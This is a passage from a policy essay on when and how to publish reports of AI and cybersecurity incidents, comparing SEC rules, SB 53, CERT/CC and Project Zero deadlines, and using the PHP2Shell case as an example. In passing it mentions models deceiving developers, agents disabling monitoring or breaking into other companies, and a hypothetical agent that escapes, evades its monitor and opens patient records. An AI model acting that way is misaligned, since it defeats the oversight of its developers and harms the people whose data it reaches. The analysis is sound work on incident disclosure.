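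If a model deceived its developer, whether that counted as a cybersecurity incident under the rule would depend on what else the model did. An agent that switched off monitoring software on Larkfield's servers would arguably have caused an unauthorized occurrence there. A model that merely gave its testers false answers would probably not have jeopardized any computer system. The same is probably true of a model that helped a customer design a weapon, since the customer was allowed to use the model.

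Materiality causes a different problem, because an incident that injures ten people may matter greatly to the public but hardly at all to the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company. The SEC tells companies to consider reputational harm as well as immediate costs, which makes some of these incidents material. But the test still depends on what investors need to know, so a small listed developer might have to disclose a modest theft while a much larger one could lawfully keep quiet about a worse theft.

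A developer that does not have to file reports with the SEC has no duty under Item 1.05. Foreign companies that file with the SEC have a lighter duty, which is to pass on what they publish or must publish elsewhere. Whether the public hears about an AI incident could therefore depend on how the developer raised its money and where it is based.

The SEC also seems unlikely to write a similar rule for AI. According to SIFMA's letter, the SEC's chair declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks, reasoning that the general rules already cover material information.

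### Could an AI law use the same design?

A legislature could copy the delay without copying the SEC's definitions. For example, California could require a developer to publish a short statement about each critical safety incident soon after reporting it to Cal OES. The state could delay the statement for 30 days at a time if it found in writing that publication would be dangerous. Cal OES could still keep the full report confidential.

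SB 53's exemption never expires, so a report stays secret if nobody acts. A rule like the SEC's would instead require an official who wants secrecy to justify it by a deadline, and then justify it again, or the information would become public.

A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to exaggerate the danger of publication, so it should not decide alone whether to delay disclosure. In the federal system, the FBI and other agencies can assess a claim about an unpatched flaw because they have handled many like it. But few officials could judge in four business days whether describing how a model evaded its monitors would help anyone else cause harm. A state might need a longer first deadline, or specialists on call.

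A delay that expires works well for a software flaw that the supplier can repair within weeks. It is less suitable when people have found a way to make a model explain how to produce a pathogen and copies of the model's weights are already on thousands of computers. Nobody can recall those copies, so the method may be as dangerous after 120 days as on the first day. A partial delay would suit such a case better than repeated extensions of complete secrecy. The developer could publish the date, the model and the kind of harm, and the state could keep the method secret for as long as the danger lasted.

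California would also do better to start its deadline when a developer discovers an incident, as SB 53 already does for reports to Cal OES, than to wait until the developer decides the incident is important enough. Under the SEC's model, a developer could spend weeks on that decision before anyone outside the company had any input.

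## Whether publishing incident details helps attackers more than defenders

The Justice Department has a few days to decide whether a company may delay disclosure, and it allows a delay only when the disclosure itself would be dangerous. Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about when disclosure is dangerous. Most of their arguments and nearly all of their measurements concern software flaws, so they apply to some AI incidents better than others.

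### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, tried to explain why experts gave opposite advice about secrecy. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his article starts from the paradox that computer-security experts said there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learned that loose lips sink ships. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that Swire called the two camps "open source" and "military" and attributed their disagreement to different assumptions.

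The open-source camp assumes that attackers will find a flaw anyway, so they learn little from its publication. Publication also brings in many programmers who can improve the defence, and other users learn what to repair. The military camp assumes that the enemy knows little and that outsiders can't help much. Each camp is right where its assumptions hold. Swire's rule is to disclose when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

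To find out which assumptions hold, Swire asks how well a hidden defence stops the first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much an attacker learns from each one, whether attackers share what they learn, and how quickly defenders can change the defence. He rates each of these as high or low, without giving numbers. A pit covered with leaves works well against the first intruder but badly against the tenth. Hidden software defences usually work as badly as the pit does against the tenth intruder, because attackers can try thousands of times from home and tell each other what they find.

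Surveillance is an exception. Someone under observation learns little from each attempt to avoid it, so secrecy helps the watcher a great deal. AI developers are in the watcher's position when they monitor customers for misuse. When a developer closes a customer's account, the customer may know only that something gave them away. A report that explained what it was would help others avoid detection.

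Swire concluded that computer security and physical security do not differ in any logical or necessary way. The security researcher Dave Aitel replied that this was "simply wrong", because you would know if he stole your chair today but might not know if someone hacked you. If Aitel is right, defenders learn less from being attacked than attackers learn from attacking, and published reports help defenders more than Swire's model implies.

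Another reader, David Byrden, objected that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, when people who favour disclosure do not want to reveal every detail (in Farber's *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, 2004). This seems right, and it matters more for incident reports than for the source code Swire mostly had in mind, because a report can leave out a paragraph and still be useful.

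Swire later added a second motive for secrecy. The Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes how a company may keep quiet to beat its competitors, regardless of what would be best for security. An agency weighing a developer's request for secrecy has to tell the two motives apart.

### Why AI knowledge may favour attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security without checking whether those views fit AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe claimed only that nobody can assume the same of AI research, not that publishing it helps attackers more.

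Their framework covers whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether each side can understand and use it. It also covers whether defenders will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to distribute. Software does well on the last two points because one supplier can write a repair and automatic updates carry it to millions of machines. But many misuses of AI target people and institutions. If a paper explains how to imitate a stranger's voice, there is no equivalent update for everyone who might be deceived over the phone.

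Several replies favor publishing incident reports. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, which are meant to let readers repeat the work, a purpose incident reports don't share. After a deliberate attack, at least one attacker already knows the method. Many AI models run only on the developer's own computers, where the developer can change them for every customer in an afternoon, so some repairs are easier to spread than an ordinary software update. The developer can't do this for copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

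### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 organizations run the storage program that the intruder used to get into Larkfield, and the supplier needs eight weeks to write a fix. All the rates below are invented.

| Each week, of the systems still exposed | Flaw unpublished | Flaw published |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers breach | 0.1% | 1% |
| Owners fix, once a fix exists | 2% | 30% |

For the first eight weeks, systems leave the exposed group only when attackers breach them. If the flaw stays secret, attackers breach 10,000 × (1 − 0.999⁸), or about 80 systems. If the supplier publishes at once, they breach 10,000 × (1 − 0.99⁸), or about 773.

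From then on, every exposed system is eventually either breached or fixed. The share breached before being fixed is the breach rate divided by the sum of the breach and fix rates. That share is 1/(1 + 30), or 3.2%, if the flaw is public and 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or 4.8%, if it is secret.

| Policy | Breaches in first eight weeks | Breaches afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 773 | 9,227 × 3.2% ≈ 298 | About 1,070 |
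| Publish with the fix | 80 | 9,920 × 3.2% ≈ 320 | About 400 |
| Never publish | 80 | 9,920 × 4.8% ≈ 472 | About 550 |

Publishing at once does badly because it multiplies attacks by ten for eight weeks while owners can do nothing. If owners had a workaround, such as changing a setting or disconnecting a machine, and could use it to protect nearly a quarter of the exposed systems each week, publishing at once would do as well as waiting for the fix.

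Publishing with the fix is better than never publishing if it increases repairs by a larger factor than attacks. Here it multiplies attacks by ten and repairs by fifteen, so publishing is better. The break-even point is a repair rate of 20% of systems a week after an announcement. If owners repaired only 15%, instead of 30%, publishing with the fix would lead to about 700 breaches, and never publishing would be better. The result therefore depends on how fast owners respond, which a legislature can't learn from theory.

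The comparison also depends on how long the policies run. Breaches accumulate slowly under silence, and their total stays below the total under publication for about fourteen months. An official who compared the two policies after one year would count roughly 370 breaches under silence and 400 under publication, and might wrongly conclude that silence is safer.

The model's result also depends on few attackers finding the flaw by themselves. If three times as many do, so that the breach rate while the flaw is secret is 0.3% a week, never publishing leads to about 1,510 breaches and publishing with the fix leads to about 550. AI tools that find flaws for anyone who asks strengthen the case for publishing by raising this rate, but they may also raise the breach rate after publication, which would weaken it.

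### Measurements from before AI attackers

Three studies estimate parts of this calculation. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) studied how long suppliers took to release fixes, using combined records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public database. After a flaw became public, the chance that its supplier would release a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

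In the worked example, that would cut the wait for a fix from eight weeks to about three, and publishing at once would lead to about 610 breaches instead of 1,070, which is still worse than waiting. The supplier might hurry just as much if it expected publication on a known date, which is the idea behind disclosure deadlines. However, the study measured only how fast suppliers write fixes, not how fast customers install them.

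*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) offers evidence that disclosure can help attackers. It used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to identify 18 flaws that malicious files had exploited before anyone published them. These secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After publication, the number of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold.

A factor of 100,000 is far larger than the tenfold increase in the example, but it is the top of a range and starts from a tiny base, since secret attacks often had only a handful of targets. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers already knew about. Publication gave the victims of those ten months of secret attacks their first chance to defend themselves. Counting every breach equally may also give these victims too little weight, because attackers tend to save a secret flaw for a target they care about.

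Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used alerts from intrusion-detection systems to compare flaws that researchers published in full immediately with flaws they released through a limited channel that informed suppliers and defenders first. Immediate publication brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once and defenders were busy, which may make the finding more relevant now that AI tools find so many flaws. But every flaw in the study eventually became public, so the study provides evidence about the timing and channel of disclosure, not about permanent secrecy.

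The example's weakest assumption is probably how quickly owners install fixes. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 19 October 2026 that, according to Moody's, flaws under attack typically take three months to patch. If that means half the systems are still open after three months, owners repair only about 5% a week, and publishing with the fix would lead to around 1,700 breaches in the example. The 2% assumed for silence might also be too generous, but the example still doesn't prove that publication is better.

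### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two days after Moody's figure appeared, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker without an account could use the flaws to run commands on a server. Nearly every step of the argument occurred in this case, at a time when both attackers and defenders had AI.

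The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how one flaw stayed secret too long. A developer saw the first signs of it in 2024, while repairing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Somebody sketched a possible attack, but nobody could show a concrete one. The work stalled and restarted for months because every proposed repair risked breaking other software and the security team decided by consensus. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". PHP's maintainers faced no public pressure, and the delay is much what Arora and colleagues would have predicted in that situation.

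On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack the flaw on 24 August. For two years nobody had been able to exploit it, but these three reports came within a fortnight. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Criminals could have bought access to the same kind of model, so after August the method was unlikely to stay secret for long.

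Fixing the PHP flaws took ten weeks and changed about 200 files. PHP's maintainers publish source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian or Red Hat, so the distributors needed the fix in advance. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the maintainers also told web firewall companies about the flaws, which let those companies protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Everyone agreed to an embargo. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the participants worried about how fast AI models can build an attack from a newly known flaw.

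The embargo broke two days before the planned release, which the Foundation then moved forward by a day.

| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | Amazon's decoy servers receive the first known attempts |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online |
| 20th, 21:57 | A request resembling an attack reaches decoys run by the firm OffSeq |
| 21st, before 08:00 | Chainguard, a distributor, publishes software containing the fix |
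| 21st, about 14:00 | PHP releases the repairs and technical details |
| 28th, 05:14 | The first successful attack on the sensors of GreyNoise, a monitoring company |

The first leak came from a forum user who did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. His post gave the identification numbers, the affected versions and an exaggerated severity score, Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its EU counterpart, CERT-EU, then told organizations to prepare to patch. CERT-EU suggested that organizations unable to patch at once take exposed systems off the public internet.

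Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The firm deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation believed the copies sped up other people's attempts. Greig (2026) wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the Foundation examined several supposed attack programs that evening and found none that worked.

Chainguard's release is the most disputed of the leaks. It let anyone compare the old software with the new and see what had changed, more than six hours before other users could get the fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified releasing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that those reports did not hold up. Amazon did find attempted attacks from 17 October, as *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported, so Lorenc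 may have been right that attacks were happening, even if the reports he relied on were weak. That would still have been a reason for everyone to release early together, which PHP's team had reserved the right to do, and a poor reason for one distributor to protect its own customers while leaving other users exposed.

### Attempts, successes and the gap between them

The time attackers needed differs greatly depending on whether one counts attempts or successes. Attempts came four days before publication, but the first success that GreyNoise recorded came almost a week after publication. Between 21 and 28 October, its sensors logged 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, and two of them succeeded, both from one address (GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026)). OffSeq's decoys only imitate a server, so they could not have recorded a success. The earliest request they captured came about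 16 hours before the patch (OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026)).

In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, the security researcher James Pavur (2026) tested this more directly by putting the key to $500 of bitcoin on a cheap server running a vulnerable PHP website and inviting the internet to steal it. In the ten hours for which he had reliable web records, the server received more than 13 million requests, and serious attempts came from about 20,000 addresses. Over the roughly 26 hours of the challenge, two people ran the program that guarded the key, but only one got the key out, using an attack he had built for that server.

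Pavur concluded that the flaws were exploitable, but that relatively unskilled people with AI and PHP's source code could not yet exploit them. The test was limited because heavy traffic kept crashing the server, which probably hindered the contestants, and because a professional criminal would be unlikely to reveal a working attack for $500. But the test is still good evidence that thousands of amateurs with a full description of a flaw may be unable to use it.

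Publication seems to have helped a few capable groups more than it helped most attackers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that by 28 October attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had reached a network linked to the US government. It attributes the attacks to hackers linked to China.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thought the embargo was worth it because the large hosting companies had the fix early and no wave of mass hacking followed. He also thought defenders had been lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the world had overreacted. Hundreds of sites went offline on 21 October as a precaution, a disruption that a count of breaches leaves out. One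 case isn't enough to separate the effect of the embargo from the effects of the panic and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched, partly because their owners run versions that PHP no longer supports. For those systems, publication only raises the risk, because more people learn of the vulnerability and almost no owners fix it.

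Two days after the emergency release, PHP also announced a related flaw before releasing a fix, and recommended that users turn off one setting until the next regular update. That update had still not been released on 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, told Barnes that this flaw was minor by comparison and needed very particular conditions. Anyone who had followed the earlier advice had already turned the setting off. The worked example would favour early publication here, because owners had an easy workaround and could protect themselves without waiting for the fix.

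### Which AI incidents have an attacker to help

**Software flaws.** Some AI incidents are ordinary software flaws in or around a model, such as the one in Larkfield's storage program. Everything above applies to them, so coordinated vulnerability disclosure suits them. Staying silent long after the fix mainly helps people who want to exploit machines that nobody has updated.

**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Developers can block a known phrasing but usually not every variation of it. On a hosted model, the developer applies the block for all customers at once, so publication doesn't speed up the repair. Publication might help other developers whose models respond to the same jailbreak, but Larkfield could write to them privately. Downloaded weights can't be recalled, so the example's fix rate is near zero for them, and anything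 that raises the breach rate only does harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies most strongly to this case, but it covers only the jailbreak method. Customers who build products on the model still need to know that the jailbreak exists.

A thief who has stolen a model's weights already has a copy, but a public report could reveal how he got in, and other thieves might use the same route until somebody closes it. The report might also tell criminals that a copy exists and may be for sale. But anyone the thief could attack with the model has a reason to want early warning. Once the developer has closed the route, the security case for hiding the theft is weak.

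**Misuse campaigns.** The people who used Larkfield's model to write phishing emails already know how they did it. A published description helps recipients recognize the emails and lets other developers look for the same customers. The risk lies in revealing how Larkfield detected the campaign, which Swire's surveillance exception covers. Indicators of compromise fall in between, because they help defenders only if widely shared, but attackers who read them can change addresses the same day.

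If a model deceives its developer during internal testing, there may be no attacker to help. The model doesn't need the report to learn what it did, and outsiders can't exploit a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Other developers could use the report to test their own models for the same behaviour. But when an agent breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the report may describe software flaws that the agent used, and these should be handled like any others.

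There are two serious exceptions. If the model is on sale, a customer might read how the misbehaviour arose and deliberately reproduce it, using the report as a jailbreak. Developers also train later models on internet text, which may include detailed accounts of how a model got past its monitors. It is uncertain how much a model would gain from such accounts, but the possibility is a reason to keep the workings of monitors out of public reports.

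SB 53 applies the same permanent exemption to all of these incidents. The risk of helping attackers is usually the weakest reason for exempting reports of deception and loss of control, where the developer's own product is the problem.

### Grading details by danger

Byrden points out that disclosure need not cover everything, which suggests considering each detail separately. The table ranks the details Larkfield could publish about the theft of its weights, from safest to most dangerous.

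| Detail | Larkfield's version | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. That it happened | "In March someone copied model weights" | Almost none | Alerts the public and other developers |
| 2. Harm and victims | The intruder also opened customer conversations | Little, though it may attract blackmailers | Lets customers protect themselves |
| 3. Affected product | The storage program and its versions | Shows where to look | Tells owners whether they are exposed |
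| 4. Traces and protective steps | Suspicious addresses, a setting to turn off | Warns the intruder and hints at the flaw | Lets owners search their records and act before a fix |
| 5. Cause | The programming mistake | A skilled attacker can start building | Lets engineers look for the same mistake elsewhere |
| 6. Recipe | Working code | Anyone can repeat the attack | Lets a few specialists test their systems |

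The PHP leaks moved up these grades in about a day. The forum post reached the third grade, and its main effect was probably to alert defenders, including two government agencies. The technical account that Wiz published on the 21st and the fix itself both belonged to the fifth grade. Anyone can read a fix to open-source software and work out the mistake, so withholding a written description after the fix is released adds little protection.

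For other details, AI is narrowing the gap between the fifth and sixth grades. Dusch said that people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before. Pavur's contest suggests that the gap was still wide for amateurs in October 2026, at least for a difficult flaw. An agency that bases a rule on that gap should expect to revise it. Dusch also found that several of the supposed attack programs that circulated in October worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP, so a claim that a working attack method is already public needs checking before anyone relies on it.

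Details graded as harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. It may be safe to publish a program's name, or to say that the mistake involved its handling of passwords, but a capable attacker who has both facts knows where to look. Someone has to read the whole text as an attacker would before release, ideally someone who did not write it.

The order also changes with the type of incident. The cause of a software flaw ranks one grade below the attack recipe, and an engineer can describe it without giving the attack away. For a jailbreak, the cause and the recipe can be the same. The AI Office could safely publish most of a European final report on a jailbreak, but it would have to leave out the inputs that produced the harmful output, perhaps permanently.

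## How time-limited confidentiality and scheduled release work

A dangerous detail usually becomes less dangerous with time. Working code that exploits the flaw in Larkfield's storage program does the most harm before the flaw is fixed, and hardly any once the old version is no longer used. A release schedule therefore sets in advance when each part of a report becomes public. Security researchers and air-accident investigators already use such schedules.

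### The parts of a schedule

A disclosure deadline has to run from some event, such as the discovery of the incident, the arrival of a report, or a company's decision that the matter is important. A company that wants secrecy can delay disclosure most easily when the deadline runs from its own decision.

Confidentiality can end on a fixed date, when a fix comes out, when an investigation closes, or when a leak makes it pointless. Many schedules combine these conditions, for example with publication at a deadline or some weeks after a fix, whichever comes first.

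If someone can extend the confidentiality period, the schedule must specify what happens when that person does nothing. By default, a report under SB 53 stays confidential permanently. The SEC rule requires the company to publish unless the Attorney General grants a delay, which lasts 30 days and can be extended by another 30 and then by 60. Whoever wants to change the default bears the burden of proof.

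A schedule with several stages also has to specify the stage at which each kind of detail is released. Early stages usually disclose only that an incident occurred, and later stages disclose its cause.

### CERT/CC's 45-day rule

CERT/CC (2000), the US coordination centre for software flaws, announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix existed. It still has this rule. The 45 days run from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the software's maker, so a maker can't delay publication by not replying.

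CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious. CERT/CC will wait longer if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It negotiates with makers but sets the date itself, based on what it thinks is best for the community overall, and it may decide not to publish a flaw at all.

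While CERT/CC waits to publish a vulnerability, it shares the information with trusted people who can contribute to a solution, and may tell operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk. When it publishes, it includes the maker's statement even if the maker disputes CERT/CC's assessment. An agency could likewise include a statement from an AI developer that disagreed with the official account of an incident.

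The rule drew criticism for being too slow. A critic named Paller told Government Technology that waiting helped attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC says 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organization and a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. It also thinks that without responsible publication, people who find flaws often feel they must publish on their own to force the maker to act.

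### Project Zero's 90-day rule

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. For over a decade, its researchers had let software makers choose when the flaws they found were made public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), so the team set a 90-day deadline.

From 2021 until November 2026, a maker that fixed a flaw by the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. A maker that committed to a fix within two weeks after the deadline could get a 14-day grace period. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days.

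Project Zero has published figures on how often makers met the deadline. They cover February 2015 to July 2025.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero's own success rate of 96.9% includes cases fixed during the grace period. Only 10 of 2,103 cases received longer exceptions. These included Spectre and Meltdown, computer processor flaws that stayed secret for 216 days.

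These numbers don't prove that the deadline caused the quick fixes, because there was no comparison group. Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both examples come from the team that wrote the policy, but they fit the finding by Arora and colleagues that makers release fixes faster once a flaw is public.

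### The trial of early notice

In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier stage of disclosure. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the maker's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical detail. He wanted to warn companies that build other firms' components into their own products, because they often take a long time to pass fixes on to users. He argued that attackers would gain nothing useful, since everyone knows complex software has flaws.

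In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the pressure on makers but thought that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless alarm. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when its competitors' products look insecure.

The public list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* allows a rough check of the earlier on-time rate. By 3 November 2026, the 90 days had run out for 46 of the flaws reported that year. Makers had closed 37 of those reports on time and three late, and six were still open. The on-time rate was 80%, a little below the earlier figure, though the sample is small. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the list shows Google's delays as well as other companies'.

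The list doesn't show whether early notice made anyone faster. Willis had also hoped the list would track how long a fix takes to reach a user's device, but the date it arrived is unknown for about four in five of the closed reports.

A similar list would let outsiders see which reports have been filed under SB 53. Cal OES could post the developer's name, the filing date and the date of the next publication without revealing anything about a flaw.

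### How AI shortened the deadlines in 2026

A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argued in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this assumption no longer holds. Two large organizations that find security flaws changed their disclosure rules in November for similar reasons.

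Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The period drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She abolished the grace period and the wait after a fix. She argued that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so the wait creates "a false sense of secrecy". Her team now also finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, and can't negotiate over each one.

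Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027. Anthropic still waits about 30 days after a fix is released before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

The two policies therefore differ on whether secrecy is still useful after a fix. The PHP case gives some support to each, since attempted attacks came before the fix but successful ones took longer. Silvanovich calls the assumption of instant attacks "imperfect", and it seems too pessimistic for difficult flaws.

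| | Clock starts | Secrecy normally ends | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First attempt to contact the maker | Day 45 | CERT/CC |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Report to the maker | 30 days after a timely fix, otherwise day 90 | Project Zero, usually by 14 days |
| Project Zero since then | Report to the maker | Day 90, later 60, then 30 | Project Zero, rarely |
| Anthropic from January 2027 | Report to the maker | At a fix or on day 30 or 45; full details about 30 days after a fix | Anthropic, normally by 14 days |

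Makers warned Project Zero against cutting the deadline all at once. They said users would be exposed while companies were still learning to work faster. Engineers might also fix a flaw that had a deadline before a worse one that didn't, and some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. In response, Silvanovich chose to shorten the deadline gradually. A legislature that sets publication dates for AI incidents could also shorten its deadlines in steps.

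### The Traffic Light Protocol

During an embargo, the people who know need to understand whom they may tell. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a document. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard from an international association of incident-response teams, defines them as follows:

- RED is for the individual recipients only.
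- AMBER is for the recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know. AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
- GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, but not for public channels.
- CLEAR is for anyone.

A recipient who wants to share information more widely has to ask the sender. Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the managers of an industry sharing group may pass an AMBER warning to the group's members, but an ordinary member who receives it may not. The guide also allows an agency with an AMBER+STRICT document to use what it learns to protect outside organizations, as long as it doesn't share the document. For example, the agency could block a suspicious address for a hospital without explaining why.

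CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol Moving to Version 2.0* (2022) notes that the protocol's labels are not legally binding, so they rely on trust. FIRST adds that they are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws, so marking an incident report RED would not by itself block a records request.

The labels also have no end date. An AMBER warning about Larkfield's storage program would still be AMBER years after the repair, unless Larkfield relabelled it. A sender could solve this by writing "AMBER until 10 June, then CLEAR", which amounts to giving permission in advance.

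Cal OES already uses the protocol for warnings about AI. On 28 April 2026 its cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin about a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The bulletin advised public bodies to patch critical flaws faster. It also mentioned that three people had gained unauthorized access to the model and that Anthropic had since revoked their access.

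The centre labelled the bulletin CLEAR. Under a standard warning on each page, documents with any other label may not go to the public or the media without the centre's approval. Cal OES could therefore use bulletins like this to publish warnings drawn from incident reports. But this one drew on material already public, including a Reuters story from six days earlier, so it is not evidence that the agency would release anything a developer had filed in confidence.

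### The air-accident timetable

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year in the United States. It publishes information about them in stages, without waiting for safety problems to be fixed.

In the first days after a major accident, a board member often acts as the main spokesperson, according to NTSB's *Media Resources*. Investigators don't announce a cause at the scene. A preliminary report of the facts they collected there typically follows within two weeks, according to NTSB's *Aviation Accident*. It can take longer, and Skift's *NTSB Outlines Investigation of Fatal D.C. Plane Crash* reported that the board expected to need up to 30 days after the January 2025 collision near Washington.

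The NTSB's rules also require it to open a public docket, a file of factual material to which it adds documents as they become available. The final report contains the analysis and the probable cause. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency generally aims to complete an investigation in 12 to 24 months, but complexity and workload can greatly affect this.

AI reporting could most usefully copy this timetable's separation of facts from causes. A developer that must explain an agent's behaviour within a week will guess, or write something too vague to be wrong. It can report dates, affected systems and the number of victims much sooner than it can explain why a model acted as it did.

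Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that federal law never allows the NTSB to release cockpit audio, though the board can later publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The board's reports are public, but nobody may use them as evidence in court, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. Lawyers can still obtain the underlying facts. CIRCIA also bars the use of reports in court but keeps them confidential. Air-accident law shows that a legislature can keep reports out of court without making them confidential.

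The comparison is limited because an airliner crash is public knowledge, whereas an AI incident may leave no trace outside the developer's computers. The NTSB also has its own investigators, and readers of a crash report can rarely use it to cause another crash.

### Proposals for AI incidents

Arnold and Llerena proposed in July 2026 that when quick reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, a law could require only a simple notice at first. The thorough report would follow once the event was over, or sooner if officials asked for it. They wanted to let engineers deal with the emergency without losing the information. If officials couldn't ask for the report early, a developer could delay it by declining to call the incident resolved.

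Their two stages govern what officials receive but set no date for informing the public. The EU's Code of Practice also has companies report in stages but does not require anyone to publish the reports.

Other proposals concern who should be told first. Bommasani and colleagues would tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* suggests that AI developers disclose significant risks and remedies to each other, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The company hoped this would make models safer and reduce misuse of deployed ones. Under such a system, developers could learn quickly from competitors' incidents, but the public might never be told about them.

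None of these proposals combines an early public notice with a set date for releasing the full report. The SEC rule comes closer because it sets a deadline for public disclosure and limits how long disclosure can be delayed, but it requires only a short statement for investors.

The software rules also can't be copied directly because different parties hold the information. Project Zero can enforce its deadline because it found the flaw itself and can publish it without the maker's consent. After an AI incident, the developer may be the only one that knows about it. A public agency would have to take the place of the outside finder, which it can do only if the developer has a duty to report to it.

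### A schedule applied day by day

Suppose California widens its definition of a critical safety incident and adopts a schedule with the invented dates below. On Monday 3 May 2027, Larkfield discovers that an agent in internal testing has escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's gateway, a program that controls connections between computers. The agent evaded Larkfield's monitor and opened patient records at a chain of dental clinics.

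| Day | Event | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (3 May) | Larkfield stops the agent, and the clock starts | Nothing yet |
| 1 (4 May) | Private warnings | The clinics learn which records the agent opened; the gateway's maker learns of the flaw |
| 3 (6 May) | First notice to Cal OES | Cal OES gets a one-page account; other developers get traces labelled AMBER |
| 7 (10 May) | Public notice | Larkfield's name, the kind of incident, whether it is over, and the next publication date |
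| 24 (27 May) | A blogger names the gateway program | Cal OES publishes a setting that protects its users |
| 30 (2 June) | Factual statement | The sequence of events, the number of patients, and the open questions |
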